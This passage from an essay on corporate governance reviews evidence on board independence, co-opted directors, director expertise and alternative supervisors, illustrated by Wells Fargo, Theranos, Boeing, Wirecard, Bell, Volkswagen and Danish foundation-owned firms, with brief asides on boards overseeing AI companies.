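The evidence is stronger for independent nominating committees than for independent boards as a whole. Of the companies without an independent majority in 2001, 95 per cent also lacked an independent nominating committee, so the rules usually made them change both at once. Many other companies already had an independent majority and needed to change only the committee, and their boards also became more responsive to poor results. When Guo and Masulis measured performance by profits instead of share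 returns, the result for nominating committees remained fairly strong, while the result for independent majorities was only weakly significant.

Even this design cannot rule out every other explanation. The companies that had to change were on average smaller, with more volatile share prices, and matching can only correct for recorded differences. The years after the change also included the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009. Guo and Masulis left out dismissals for breaking the law or company rules, which would have made the comparison less clear. Those dismissals had risen more at the companies that needed new independent directors, which suggests that their boards had also become stricter about misconduct.

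Knyazeva, Knyazeva and Masulis (2013) used geography, rather than a change in the rules, to study the effects of board independence. A company in a region with many qualified executives can find outside directors easily, however well its own chief executive is doing. Guo and Masulis report that the study found boards made more independent by this local supply were more likely to dismiss the chief executive after poor results, and that their companies performed better. The study excluded the largest quarter of companies, which can recruit directors from anywhere. But a region with many potential directors may also have many potential chief executives, which could help explain the dismissals because a board is more willing to dismiss someone it can easily replace.

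Kim and Lu found in *Unintended Consequences of the Independent Board Requirement on CEO Power* that chief executives who lost influence under the rules filled more of the senior management posts with people they had hired, promoted or worked with before. Directors at these companies may be more willing to act on bad news, but they depend on managers who owe their jobs to the chief executive to report much of it.

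### Directors who arrived after the chief executive

An independent director may still owe their seat to the chief executive. Hwang and Kim (2009) suggested that chief executives favour candidates who share their views or social ties, which the stock exchange's definition of independence mostly ignores. Coles and colleagues used a simpler test that anyone can apply from public records. They counted "co-opted" directors, those who joined the board after the current chief executive took office.

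On the average board in the sample, 69 per cent of directors were independent, but 47 per cent were co-opted, meaning they joined after the chief executive took office. Only about a third of directors were independent and had joined before the chief executive. As a chief executive's tenure went on, the share of independent directors stayed roughly constant, while co-opted directors gradually replaced the others.

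When the co-opted share of the board was one standard deviation (about 32 percentage points) above average, the link between share performance and forced departures was almost two thirds weaker. On a fully co-opted board, it nearly disappeared. Once Coles and colleagues took co-option into account, the overall share of independent directors made no significant difference. Co-opted directors who were formally independent seemed to be no stricter than those who were not.

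The previous evidence on long-serving chief executives could not show whether directors were patient with them because they had earned it or because they controlled the board. Coles and colleagues come closer to separating these explanations, because they compare boards within the same company and allow for the chief executive's time in office. But they measure performance over only one year, so a chief executive who did well in earlier years may still have earned both the directors' patience and a say in who joined the board.

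The way Coles and colleagues count dismissals is a more serious problem. They treat every departure after age 60 as voluntary, and chief executives with heavily co-opted boards have usually been in office longer, so they are likely to be older. Jenter and Lewellen showed that poor results do drive out older chief executives, but this way of counting misses those dismissals. Co-opted boards may therefore be less lenient than they appear. When Coles and colleagues removed the part of co-option that a chief executive's time in office could explain, co-opted boards still appeared more lenient, but the result was statistically weaker.

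One of the study's estimates also does not fit well with the idea that co-opted boards protect the chief executive. At average performance, chief executives were more likely to be forced out when more of the board was co-opted. This may be a by-product of the method, since co-option builds up over time and so tends to be highest just before a chief executive leaves. Either way, the study supports the claim that co-opted boards respond less to poor results better than it supports the claim that they hardly ever dismiss anyone.

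Coles and colleagues then used the 2002 rules as a test. Many companies complied by adding independent directors, who counted as co-opted. The estimated effect of co-option had the same sign as before but was significant only at the 10 per cent level.

Guo and Masulis, by contrast, found that the same rules made boards stricter. Both findings can be right if a new director's strictness depends on who chose them. A count of everyone who joined after the chief executive includes both the chief executive's friends and people an independent committee found on its own. Guo and Masulis's results for nominating committees suggest that directors found by an independent committee are stricter, though neither study tracked who proposed each director.

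### How costly dismissal seems to directors

Another approach uses the rarity of dismissals to infer how costly directors find them. If dismissal had no cost, the board in the earlier example would replace half of all new chief executives after one year, but real boards dismiss only 2 or 3 per cent a year. In 2010, the economist Luke Taylor asked how high the cost to directors must be for the standard model to match this rate. Celentano extended Taylor's model and found that boards behave as if dismissing a chief executive were very costly.

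In Celentano's version, the part of the cost that falls on the directors personally is proportional to

$$c_0 + c_1(1-i)^2,$$

where $i$ is the independent share of the board. Every director bears the fixed part, $c_0$, which includes stress, extra work and possible damage to his or her reputation. The second part comes from directors who lose an ally when the chief executive goes. If the independent share rises from 60 to 80 per cent, $(1-i)^2$ falls from 0.16 to 0.04, so three quarters of this part disappears. The fixed part does not change at all. On this account, some reluctance would remain even if every director were independent.

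The estimated size of these costs depends on how many departures are counted as dismissals. Taylor counted 17 per cent as forced. If poor results cause about half of all departures, as Jenter and Lewellen's higher estimate implies, boards are less reluctant to dismiss chief executives than Taylor's model suggests. Taylor and Celentano also both assume that a chief executive's ability never changes, which fits badly with the finding that boards ignore results more than a few years old. Their models help show what independence could and could not change, but their cost estimates are much less reliable.

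### Independent boards that went along: Enron and Wells Fargo

Having a majority of outside directors did not stop the board of Enron, the energy company, from approving a conflict of interest. In 1999 the board set aside the company's rule against such conflicts so that its finance chief, Andrew Fastow, could run partnerships that did business with Enron. Enron used the partnerships to make its accounts look healthier than they were, and it went bankrupt in December 2001. The directors later had to pay investors $168 million, according to Adams and colleagues, though insurance covered all but $13 million.

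Independent directors now hold about 85 per cent of board seats at American public companies, according to Hill and Nili's *Independence Reconceived* (2023). They argue that the usual definition of independence addresses only part of the problem. A director without ties to management has less reason to let managers enrich themselves. But managers can also do great damage while sincerely trying to help the company, for example by pursuing growth without thinking enough about the risks. Hill and Nili put Boeing's production of the 737 MAX airliner in this category. Directors with no ties to these managers may still go along with them, especially if the plan seems to be working.

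The main example is the bank Wells Fargo. In September 2016 it faced $185 million in fines because its staff had boosted sales figures by opening more than 1.5 million bank accounts and 500,000 credit cards without customers' consent. It dismissed 5,300 employees and later paid $3 billion to settle further claims. Since 2005, the board had received regular reports showing that improper sales practices were the leading subject of complaints to the bank's internal ethics line.

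The lead independent director was Stephen Sanger, a former chief executive of General Mills who had also served on the boards of Target and Pfizer. Fama and Jensen expected a reputation like his to make outside directors vigilant. In 2018 the Federal Reserve told him in a letter that he did not appear to have led the independent directors in pressing managers for more information and action, even after he knew how serious the problems were.

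Wells Fargo's directors would have had to act on complaints from staff while the sales figures still looked good. A safety board would face the same difficulty with a chief executive who takes dangerous risks while the company is thriving. Research on dismissals offers little evidence about such cases, because it measures failure by share prices and profits. Wells Fargo's chief executive, John Stumpf, left in October 2016, a month after the fines, and the bank called it a retirement. He was 63, so a researcher using Parrino's method would count him as dismissed only if news reports said that the board had pushed him out.

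## Do outside directors know enough to judge?

Stephen Sanger counted as an independent director of Wells Fargo and had run a large company, yet he did not press the bank's managers hard enough once he knew how serious its problems were. Hambrick, Misangyi and Park (2015) argue in *The Quad Model for Identifying a Corporate Director's Potential for Effective Monitoring* that a director needs four things to oversee managers well: independence, expertise in the matter at hand, enough time, and the motivation to do tiring and sometimes unpleasant work for the shareholders.

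### Four conditions in one person

Hambrick and his co-authors think the four qualities multiply, so a director who completely lacks one gets little use out of the other three. Expertise depends on the subject. A retired accounting-firm partner may be very good at spotting false accounts but have no idea whether a proposed takeover makes sense.

Some evidence suggests that time matters. *Are Busy Boards Effective Monitors?* (Fich and Shivdasani, 2006) defines a board as busy if most of its outside directors held three or more directorships. Companies with busy boards were less profitable, and poor results raised the chance of a change of chief executive by less. Boards that were independent but busy responded to poor results no more strongly than boards dominated by insiders. As for motivation, Hambrick and colleagues cite Westphal and Khanna (2003), who studied directors who had taken part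 in moves against a chief executive, such as a dismissal. Fellow directors on their other boards tended to shun them afterwards and stopped asking for their advice.

Most research describes a board by its averages, such as the share of independent directors. Hambrick and colleagues think this explains why its results are so weak. In one comparison they cite, unaffiliated directors held 71 per cent of the seats at companies that committed fraud and 75 per cent at similar companies that did not. A board can have many independent directors, several experts and several people with time to spare, but no single director who is independent, has the expertise and has the time.

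Hambrick and colleagues therefore propose counting the directors who meet all four conditions. Having one such director on a given subject should predict a board's success better than any of the usual averages, and having two or more should help far more than having one. A lone critic is easy to dismiss as a crank, and directors who stay quiet tend to take each other's silence to mean all is well. When a second informed person agrees with the critic, the others have to deal with the argument. The proposal draws on experiments in which small groups worked on problems with a correct answer. Groups generally got it right if two members had the answer, but one was often not enough.

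Some invented numbers show how rare such directors could be. Let $i$, $e$, $t$ and $m$ be the shares of directors with independence, expertise on some subject, time and motivation. If the qualities are unrelated to each other, the chance that a board of $n$ directors has nobody with all four is

$$(1 - i\,e\,t\,m)^n.$$

Suppose that 80 per cent of directors are independent, a quarter understand the subject, half have the time and half have the motivation. Then one director in twenty has all four qualities. About 60 per cent of ten-member boards would have no such director, and only 9 per cent would have two or more. Making every director independent would lower the share of boards with no such director from 60 per cent to 52. Doubling the share of directors who understand the subject would instead lower it to 35. Most American directors are already independent, so on this reasoning a company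 has more to gain from improving the other three qualities.

Hambrick and colleagues described how to test their theory but did not test it, and the qualities are probably related. Expertise and independence can conflict. Tung (2011), in *The Puzzle of Independent Directors*, describes how Hwang and Kim measured social ties at the hundred largest American companies. Their five kinds of tie included a shared industry and a shared academic discipline, and they treated a director with two or more ties to the chief executive as socially dependent. Where most directors were independent in both the usual and the social sense, the chief executive earned $3.3 million a year less, when the average was $12.8 million. But a shared industry and discipline also enable a director to understand the chief executive's work. In a small field such as AI research, a board that excluded everyone with such ties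 might exclude most of the people who could understand that work.

### When the company is hard to understand

An outside director's ignorance should do less harm at a company that is easy to understand. Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010), in *When are outside directors effective?*, tested this using American rules that made many companies appoint more independent directors. They compared companies that did not meet the rules in 2000 with companies that did, and followed both groups until 2005. They estimated how hard it was for outsiders to learn about a company from the number of stock analysts who forecast its earnings, how much the forecasts differed, and how inaccurate they were.

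On average, the extra independent directors made no detectable difference to performance, but that average combined two opposite effects. Tung reports that in the quarter of companies where information was easiest to get, a 10 per cent increase in the share of independent directors went with a return on assets 1.3 per cent higher, a Tobin's q 8.1 per cent higher and an annual share return 3.8 per cent higher. In the quarter where information was hardest to get, the same increase went with falls of 1.7, 15.8 and 2.4 per cent in those measures.

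Guo and Masulis found that these rules made boards more likely to dismiss a chief executive after poor results. Together, the two findings suggest that at a company outsiders cannot easily judge, a stricter board may dismiss more chief executives without getting better at choosing which ones to dismiss. Neither study tested this directly, and the loss could equally come from worse advice or from chief executives who withhold information.

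The measure of information costs has problems too. Tung points out that directors see much more than stock analysts do, so a company that analysts find hard to understand may be clear to its board. Companies also influence how well analysts understand them by giving more or less guidance about future earnings. If opacity is partly a choice, a board can try to reduce it.

Duchin and his co-authors also checked whether directors' expertise explained the results. They recorded whether directors had financial expertise, held an academic post, or worked as an executive or consultant elsewhere, and none of these had a significant effect on performance. This counts against the idea that boards mainly need more experts, but these qualifications are very general. A finance professor may know no more about drug trials than anyone else on a drug company's board. Banks are a better test, because financial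 expertise there is knowledge of the business itself.

### Bank boards in the financial crisis

*Subprime Crisis and Board (In-)Competence* (Hau and Thum, 2009) studied the 29 largest German banks, some private and some state-owned. From the start of 2007 to the third quarter of 2008, the state-owned banks' losses and write-downs, adjusted for size, were about three times those of the private banks. Taxpayers had to rescue four fully or partly state-owned banks.

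Hau and Thum went through the biographies of 593 supervisory board members and asked fourteen yes-or-no questions about each, such as whether the person had ever worked in banking. Three questions concerned education, six finance and five management. Each yes counted as one point, and a board's score was its members' average. Hau told INSEAD Knowledge that the private banks' boards scored about three times as high on finance, although the two groups had similar levels of education. Banks whose boards scored lower on finance lost more in the crisis.

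State ownership could have caused both the weak boards and the losses, for instance if low pay drove away good managers. But executives at the state-owned banks earned only 9.5 per cent less. Hau and Thum also used the number of politically appointed board members to predict each board's financial competence, since these appointments depend on who owns the bank and not on how it is doing. This predicted competence was still related to losses.

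This method works only if political appointees affect losses solely through their lack of competence, which is doubtful. They might also push a bank to expand for regional prestige. The state-owned regional banks lost their government guarantees for new borrowing in 2005. They had borrowed heavily beforehand, while it was still cheap, so they had a lot of money to invest just as American mortgage securities were booming. A more competent board might have questioned the plan to borrow and invest so much, but part of the gap in losses probably comes from that plan rather than from the board.

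Spain offers a similar comparison within one type of bank, its savings banks, or *cajas*. They had no shareholders, and regional politicians had a large say in who ran them. *Did Good Cajas Extend Bad Loans?* (Cuñat and Garicano, 2010) found that *cajas* whose chairs had no banking experience or no postgraduate education lent more to property developers before the crisis, and that more of their loans went bad during it. In their research survey, *Is Insufficient Supervisory Board Competence a Risk Factor for Banks?*, Hau, Radach and Thum (2024) list the effect of political influence in the *cajas* study as unclear for lending and negative only for credit ratings. Many chairs also helped to run their banks, so the results may reflect the competence of managers as much as that of supervisors.

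Most of the other studies in that survey found that banks with more competent boards did better, though they define competence in different ways. An American study of 479 banks by Fernandes and Fich (2023) separated financial experience that directors had gained on the bank's own board from experience they brought with them. Banks whose directors had more of the first kind tended to have stronger capital and receive less government rescue money, while the effect of the second kind was unclear. If directors learn mostly on the job, a board needs people who stay for some years. However, *Zombie Board* (2018) reports that company value rises with directors' time on the board up to a point and then falls, as familiarity with managers starts to outweigh what directors have learned.

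Since 2009 German law has required a bank's supervisory board to have, as a group, the knowledge needed to supervise its managers. When Hau and colleagues scored the 17 surviving banks again in 2023, most boards had improved only slightly and the state-owned banks were still well behind. The regulator had rejected very few candidates. Requiring "knowledge, skills and experience" seems to have little effect unless someone is prepared to reject well-connected candidates who lack them.

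### Experts who approve of the risk

In *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014) found that American banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the financial crisis, measured from either balance sheets or share prices. This contrasts with the evidence so far, which suggests that directors who understand finance make banks safer. The banks with more experts did slightly better than others before the crisis and much worse during it. Minton and colleagues found no sign that powerful chief executives had picked experts who would simply approve their plans.

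The experts may have understood the risks. Suppose a bank has assets of 100 and debts of 95, so its shareholders have 5 at stake. A new strategy has a 90 per cent chance of earning 4 and a 10 per cent chance of losing 45. Shareholders can lose only their 5, so they expect to gain $0.9 \times 4 - 0.1 \times 5 = 3.1$. The bank's lenders, or the taxpayers who rescue them, bear the other 40. Counting everyone, the strategy loses 0.9 on average. A director who works for the shareholders and can do this calculation should vote for the strategy, while one who cannot follow the calculation may vote against the strategy out of nervousness.

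Hau and Thum recognised that shareholders have this incentive, but thought poor supervision mattered more. That may have been true of German state-owned banks, whose boards apparently let managers buy securities that no director understood. The American banks had a different problem, which more expertise would not solve and might make worse.

Expertise makes directors better at pursuing whatever goal they already have, which severely limits the case for it. If the people who bear the worst losses have no say on the board, an expert board may only be more skilful at taking risks at their expense. Motivation has the same problem. Hambrick and colleagues want directors to be motivated to serve shareholders, and recommend that they buy shares with their own money. That could be the wrong motivation for a board whose job is to prevent harm to the public.

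### Theranos: eminence instead of knowledge

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003 to run many laboratory tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. Investors valued the company at about $9 billion in 2014. By then its board included the former secretaries of state George Shultz and Henry Kissinger, the former defence secretary William Perry, a former senator, an admiral and a Marine general. None of the outside directors specialised in laboratory testing, though William Frist had been a heart surgeon before he entered the Senate and William Foege was a distinguished epidemiologist. In October 2015 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Theranos was running most of its tests on other companies' machines. A jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors in January 2022.

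The board did hear about the problems. In *Bad Blood* (2018), John Carreyrou, the journalist who broke the story, recounts that Shultz's grandson, who worked at Theranos, told Shultz in 2014 that the company's quality checks were unreliable. Shultz believed Holmes instead. To decide between them on the merits, he needed to know the normal failure rate in a blood laboratory, and he had no way of knowing it. So he relied on his opinion of the two people, and Holmes had impressed him.

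Carreyrou also describes an earlier director who came close to meeting all four conditions. Avie Tevanian, a former head of software at Apple, noticed in 2007 that the product kept being delayed and asked to see the contracts behind the company's revenue forecasts. He did not get them. The chairman told him that Holmes wanted him to leave, and he resigned. A few months later, in 2008, two managers warned the board that the forecasts were exaggerated. The remaining directors decided to replace Holmes as chief executive and called her in to tell her, but changed their minds after she talked to them for about two hours. Tevanian could have told them which of her answers to doubt. By the time Shultz's grandson spoke up in 2014, the board could hardly have dismissed Holmes, because she had given herself nearly all the votes in December 2013.

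### What directors have a legal duty to find out

Delaware courts require directors to try to stay informed, though not to be experts. The rule comes from a 1996 case about Caremark, a healthcare company that paid about $250 million in fines and reimbursements after its employees paid doctors for referring patients. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to notice. In approving a settlement, Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has an adequate system for reporting problems to them.

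Directors can breach this duty by making no effort to set up such a system, or by knowingly ignoring the reports it produces. Shareholders have to prove bad faith, not just carelessness, and judges dismissed nearly all of these claims before trial for more than twenty years after the Caremark decision. During that time, a board that received regular reports was practically safe from liability, regardless of what the reports contained.

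The Delaware Supreme Court made the duty more demanding in Marchand v. Barnhill (2019). Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice cream company, sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. According to the complaint, the board had no food safety committee, no regular discussion of food safety and no procedure for managers to report on it. Managers had received several reports of listeria that never reached the directors. The company replied that it followed food regulations and that managers briefed the board on operations. The court held that this did not show that the board itself had tried to monitor food safety, which was "mission critical" for a company that sold only food, and let the case proceed.

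Two years later the Delaware Court of Chancery applied this reasoning to Boeing. A 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed in October 2018 and killed 189 people. A second, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed in March 2019 and killed 157. In both crashes, software that relied on a single sensor had repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down.

The shareholders had obtained many of the board's papers, so their complaint could be unusually specific. Boeing's managers told the directors a lot about production schedules, costs and sales, but they had no regular duty to report on aircraft safety and chose what to include when they did mention it. No board committee was responsible for safety, and the audit committee, which was responsible for risk in general, concentrated on financial risk. Employees' complaints about safety went to managers but did not reach the board. After the first crash, the directors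 waited more than three weeks before holding a conference call about it, and mostly accepted the chief executive's assurance that the aircraft was safe. In February 2019, a month before the second crash, they considered an investigation of their own and put it off.

Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn ruled in September 2021 that, if these allegations were true, the directors had failed both to set up a system for monitoring safety and to respond to an obvious warning. The directors settled before trial, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. Their insurers paid Boeing $237.5 million, and the company agreed to add a director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety. In Hill and Nili's view, Boeing's independent directors went along with managers' disregard for safety. The board did not dismiss the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, until December 2019, nine months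 after the second crash.

These cases give a board a strong reason to set up a safety committee and put safety on the agenda, but they do much less to ensure that anyone on the committee understands what it receives. A director who spends an hour each quarter looking at safety charts she cannot interpret has probably done her legal duty. The law also punishes directors only after a disaster, and an insurer usually pays. Boeing's settlement went further than the legal duty by requiring the board to include someone who knew the subject.

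### Wirecard: the managers' account of themselves

German law gave the supervisory board of Wirecard, a German payments company, wide powers to obtain information. For years the board made little use of them, and it had no audit committee until 2019. When the *Financial Times* reported in January 2019 that staff in Singapore appeared to have forged contracts, the company denied it and the supervisory board stood by the chief executive, Markus Braun. The financial regulator in effect backed him too, by filing a criminal complaint against the journalists.

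In October 2019, after further articles and pressure from investors, the supervisory board hired the accounting firm KPMG for a special audit. KPMG reported in April 2020 that it could not confirm whether much of Wirecard's reported business in Asia existed. This business, which supposedly ran through outside partners, had supplied most of the company's profits. The supervisors still left Braun in office. He resigned in June, after the company's regular auditor, EY, refused to approve the accounts because €1.9 billion was missing. Wirecard filed for insolvency six days later.

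Germany responded to the Wirecard scandal in 2021 with a law that requires listed companies to have an audit committee and their supervisory boards to include one expert in accounting and another in auditing. The law also lets audit committee members question department heads through the chair. These are sensible changes, but Wirecard's auditor, EY, had plenty of accounting experts, and they had approved the company's accounts for a decade. The missing money was supposedly in accounts at two banks in the Philippines. In June 2020, both banks said that Wirecard was not a customer and that the documents showing the accounts were false. A supervisory board member could have had someone ask the banks sooner without understanding the payments business.

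## Supervisors chosen by voters, workers and foundations

At most of the companies described so far, either the investors or the chief executive chose the board. Investors usually want a failing chief executive to go. But directors who work for investors may knowingly approve a risk if other people will bear most of the losses, as happened at the American banks before the financial crisis. One remedy is to let another group choose the supervisors. Voters elect city councils, German workers elect up to half of a company's supervisory board, and many large Danish companies belong to foundations whose boards fill their own vacancies.

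Supervisors chosen by voters, workers or foundations do not owe their seats to the chief executive and have little to gain from a higher share price. They may also know things that outside directors don't. According to the shareholders who sued Boeing, employees' complaints about safety never reached the board. A mechanic on the board could have raised them directly.

Critics usually object that supervisors chosen this way may not understand the business, lose none of their own money if it fails, and may disagree about its purpose. The politicians on the boards of German state-owned banks, for example, knew little about finance. In 1979 the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling predicted that workers with a say in running a company would start "eating it up", turning its assets into benefits for themselves until investors would no longer supply capital (quoted in Jäger and Schoefer,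 *Worker Voice and Firm Governance*, 2026).

### City councils and their managers

American city councils do dismiss the managers they hire. *Political Conflict or Professional Advancement* (DeHoog and Whitaker, 1990) distinguishes managers who leave after conflict with the council from those who leave for a better job. An election can cause the first kind of departure, since a new majority may want its own manager.

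Reformers promoted this form of government in the early 1900s to counter the corrupt political machines that ran many big cities. *Ethics by Design* (Nelson and Afonso, 2019) examined cities with more than 10,000 people between 1990 and 2010 and counted 146 corruption cases that ended in convictions. Cities with managers were 57 per cent less likely to have corruption, according to the National Civic League's *Study Shows Less Corruption in City Manager Systems*. The League is not neutral, because it helped to create this form of government, but the study itself appeared in an academic journal.

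This is surprising, because voters can remove an elected mayor directly but can only remove a manager through the council. Perhaps a manager's training and hopes of a job in another city matter more than the threat of losing an election. But cities choose their form of government, and a prosperous suburb whose residents follow local politics may be both more likely to hire a manager and less likely to have corrupt officials. Counting convictions also misses undiscovered corruption, such as that in Bell, California, before July 2010.

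### Bell: a council with a reason not to ask

Bell is a small, poor city of about 40,000 people near Los Angeles, with an elected council and an appointed chief administrative officer, Robert Rizzo. In July 2010 the *Los Angeles Times* revealed that Rizzo earned nearly $800,000 a year. Experts thought this was almost certainly far more than any other city administrator in the country earned (Los Angeles Times, *Bell is on brink of a fiscal crisis, state audit says*, 2013). Rizzo's pay rose by 12 per cent every year, enough to double it in about six years. His assistant, Angela Spaccia, had the same annual rises, and her pay had gone from $102,310 in 2003 to $376,203, according to the Los Angeles Times (2010).

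The council had the formal powers to stop this. The city's charter required council approval for any spending above $25,000. Yet the Los Angeles Times' *Bell’s Rizzo mishandled state and federal funds, state audit finds* (2010) reports that Rizzo himself approved a contract with an architectural firm, which the city paid from $185,000 of state grants. When Rizzo did ask the council for something, it agreed with "little or no question or deliberation", according to a state audit that PublicCEO quotes. The auditors also found that the city had nearly doubled its charges for services such as sewers and rubbish collection without asking voters, and had illegally spent more than $1 million of the money on raises for Rizzo and Spaccia.

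Voters and the press had paid little attention before the *Los Angeles Times* asked for the salaries under California's public records law. In 2005 the council held a special election on whether Bell should adopt its own charter. All five councillors urged people to vote yes, saying that a charter would give the city more control over its affairs. They did not mention that it would also exempt them from a new state limit on councillors' pay. The measure passed by 336 votes to 54. Rizzo and Spaccia had also tried to keep salaries secret, according to a judge who later heard a dispute over the police chief's pension.

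An outside accounting firm audited the city, but the state controller, John Chiang, said the firm appeared to have been a "rubberstamp". The firm disagreed, saying it had carried out at least 17 procedures to address the risk of fraud and that Bell's employees had misled it, The Bond Buyer reports. Even by the firm's own account, the audit did not protect the city from the employees who supplied the information.

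Many small cities have low turnout and little press coverage without suffering anything like this. Bell's councillors also had a strong personal reason not to examine salaries, because publicly questioning Rizzo's would have drawn attention to their own. According to LAist, they received only $150 a month for sitting on the council but much more for serving on city boards, which seldom met and sometimes finished in a minute. The Los Angeles Times' *Bell council used little-noticed ballot measure to skirt state salary limits* found that their total pay rose from $61,992 a year to at least $96,996 after the 2005 vote.

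Rizzo resigned under pressure within weeks of the first reports. The following March, voters recalled the mayor and other council members, and in 2013 a jury convicted five of six former council members of misappropriating public money. Voters could remove the council quickly once they knew about the salaries, but neither the council nor the auditor had told them for years, and they found out from a newspaper.

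### Workers on the board

German workers elect a third of the supervisory board in companies with 501 to 2,000 employees. In larger companies they elect half, but the chair's second vote usually lets the shareholders decide tied votes. Workers vote by secret ballot. Most of their representatives also sit on the company's works council, which negotiates with managers over matters such as working hours and layoffs, so they have regular contact with staff and management.

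Simply comparing companies with and without worker directors would mostly compare big companies with small ones. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2019), later published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, avoids this problem by using a change in German law. Until 1994, even small German stock corporations had to reserve a third of the supervisory board for workers, unless one family owned the whole company. A new law then abolished the requirement for small corporations founded on or after 10 August 1994 but kept it for older ones. The cut-off date came from a last-minute political compromise, and founders do not seem to have delayed incorporation to take advantage of it. Companies founded just before and after that date should therefore have been alike in most other ways.

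Wages were nearly the same. The main estimates put them 0.4 to 2.3 per cent higher at companies with worker directors, and the study could rule out a difference of more than about 4 per cent. Companies with worker directors also had, if anything, more capital per worker and produced 2 to 8 per cent more per worker. The study found no sign of lower profits.

Other countries have had similar results. In 1991, Finland gave workers in firms with at least 150 employees a right to representation. Jäger and Schoefer report small gains in wages and larger ones in productivity, with no sign of harm to investment. Finnish firms negotiate the form of representation with their workers, and it often involves sharing information more than votes. In France, where labour relations are more hostile, putting workers on the boards of large firms in 2015 also seems to have had little effect.

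This evidence counts strongly against Jensen and Meckling's prediction, at least where workers are in the minority. But it does little to show that workers make good supervisors. Shareholders could always outvote the worker directors in the German study, which may be why so little changed, and most of the companies were small and unlisted. The study also did not test whether boards with worker directors were quicker to dismiss a bad chief executive.

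### Volkswagen: a majority for growth

Workers had much more influence at the carmaker Volkswagen. Between 2007 and 2015 it sold about eleven million vehicles with software that cheated on emissions tests, hiding nitrogen oxide emissions up to 40 times the legal limit. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Bug at Volkswagen* (2016) blames the scandal partly on who chose the supervisory board.

Workers elected ten of the twenty members of Volkswagen's supervisory board. The Porsche and Piëch families held 31.5 per cent of the equity but 50.7 per cent of the shareholders' votes, and controlled five seats. The state of Lower Saxony had 20 per cent of the votes and the right to appoint two members. The workers' and the state's members together formed a majority, so the families could not dismiss a chief executive whom both groups supported. Steitz and Waldersee explain that a special law also required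 two thirds of the board to agree before the company could build or move a factory, which gave the workers' members a veto.

In April 2015, this coalition stopped Ferdinand Piëch, the chairman and a former chief executive, from removing Martin Winterkorn. Piëch had chosen Winterkorn as chief executive himself but was unhappy with the company's performance. The head of the works council and the premier of Lower Saxony both supported Winterkorn, as did Piëch's cousin, Wolfgang Porsche, and Piëch resigned. Winterkorn left that September, within a week of American regulators making the cheating public.

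An article on the CLS Blue Sky Blog argues that Volkswagen's main supervisors all wanted growth. Piëch wanted to build the world's largest carmaker, the workers and the state wanted jobs, and none of them had much reason to ask how the company achieved its sales. The article adds that worker seats can weaken supervision at German companies more generally, because shareholders' representatives often settle matters privately with managers, and the full board may meet less often or receive its papers just before a meeting.

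The argument about growth is plausible, but one scandal is not enough evidence that worker seats were to blame. Wells Fargo's board also failed to stop cheating that boosted sales, although its members were not elected to protect jobs. Piëch's quarrel with Winterkorn was about results, so dismissing Winterkorn in April would not necessarily have exposed the software. The failed attempt to dismiss him is better evidence that workers can protect a chief executive who suits them.

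The Volkswagen case had also shown that managers can buy the support of elected representatives. Just Auto reported in 2005 that prosecutors had begun investigating allegations that managers made improper deals with workers' representatives to win support for cost cuts and other unpopular measures. Courts later convicted the personnel director, Peter Hartz, and the former head of the works council, Klaus Volkert. As in Bell, a supervisor had been elected but still became financially dependent on the people he was supposed to watch.

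### Foundations that own companies

An industrial foundation is a nonprofit organisation that controls a business. A founder typically sets one up late in life, so that people he trusts will keep the company going after his death, and in Denmark he cannot take the gift back. He chooses the first board, which usually fills its own vacancies from then on. The Carlsberg Foundation is an exception, because the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences appoints its whole board. The foundation uses its votes to choose the company's directors, who appoint the chief executive. (The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust also choose company directors.)

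Foundations control a quarter of Denmark's 100 largest companies, according to *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2018). The foundations' boards face little outside pressure. Members receive a fixed fee averaging about $13,000 a year and rarely if ever own shares in the company. Their average age is 64, so few are trying to impress a future employer. Outsiders cannot vote them out, cannot buy the company without their agreement, and generally cannot sue them for managing it badly. A government regulator can replace them for gross violations of the law or the foundation's charter, but not for incompetence. Hansmann and Thomsen knew of only one recent case where it had done so.

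Danish foundation-owned companies are, on average, about as profitable as other Danish companies, although standard economic theory predicts that companies under such boards will do badly. This comparison may overstate their relative performance, because foreign buyers often take over the most profitable of the other companies, which then drop out of the figures. Small foundation-owned companies do worse than their rivals, while large ones do better. *Foundation Owned Firms in Germany* found somewhat weaker financial results at these firms than at similar family firms. Even so, the results are much better than one would expect if supervisors worked hard only for money or from fear of dismissal.

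Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that foundation directors identify with the founder and want to continue his work. They also scored 110 Danish foundations from 0 to 5 on their distance from the companies they own, with points for such things as a mostly separate board, a separate office and ownership of more than one company. Each extra point was associated with a return on assets about 1.1 percentage points higher, against an average of 5.0 per cent.

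Companies earned 6.4 per cent on their assets when no more than two of their directors sat on the foundation's board, and 3.8 per cent when three or more did. But they did best when the two boards overlapped slightly, usually by one or two people, and worse with no overlap. This fits the earlier evidence that a board of outsiders needs somebody who knows the company from the inside.

A profitable company can more easily afford a separate office and outside directors, so profits might have led to separation. Hansmann and Thomsen checked this with older data. A foundation's separation score in 1998 predicted its company's profits five to ten years later, but higher profits in 1998 did not predict a higher score later. This suggests that separation came first, although profits in a single year are a noisy measure.

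Separation also seems to affect whether chief executives keep their jobs. About 6.5 per cent of the companies changed chief executive each year, which is low by international standards. Each extra point on the score multiplied the odds of a change by about 1.6, and there was weaker evidence that the effect was larger when profits were low. Hansmann and Thomsen could not tell dismissals from retirements. Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues also found in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018) that foundation-owned companies replace managers less often, borrow less and survive longer than other companies.

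Thomsen and colleagues treat this stability as a sign of long-term thinking. That is probably only part of the explanation, because the foundations that changed chief executives least also had the least profitable companies. Some of those foundations had almost the same board as the company, and their directors may have been reluctant to dismiss someone they had appointed and worked with.

### Novo Nordisk in 2025

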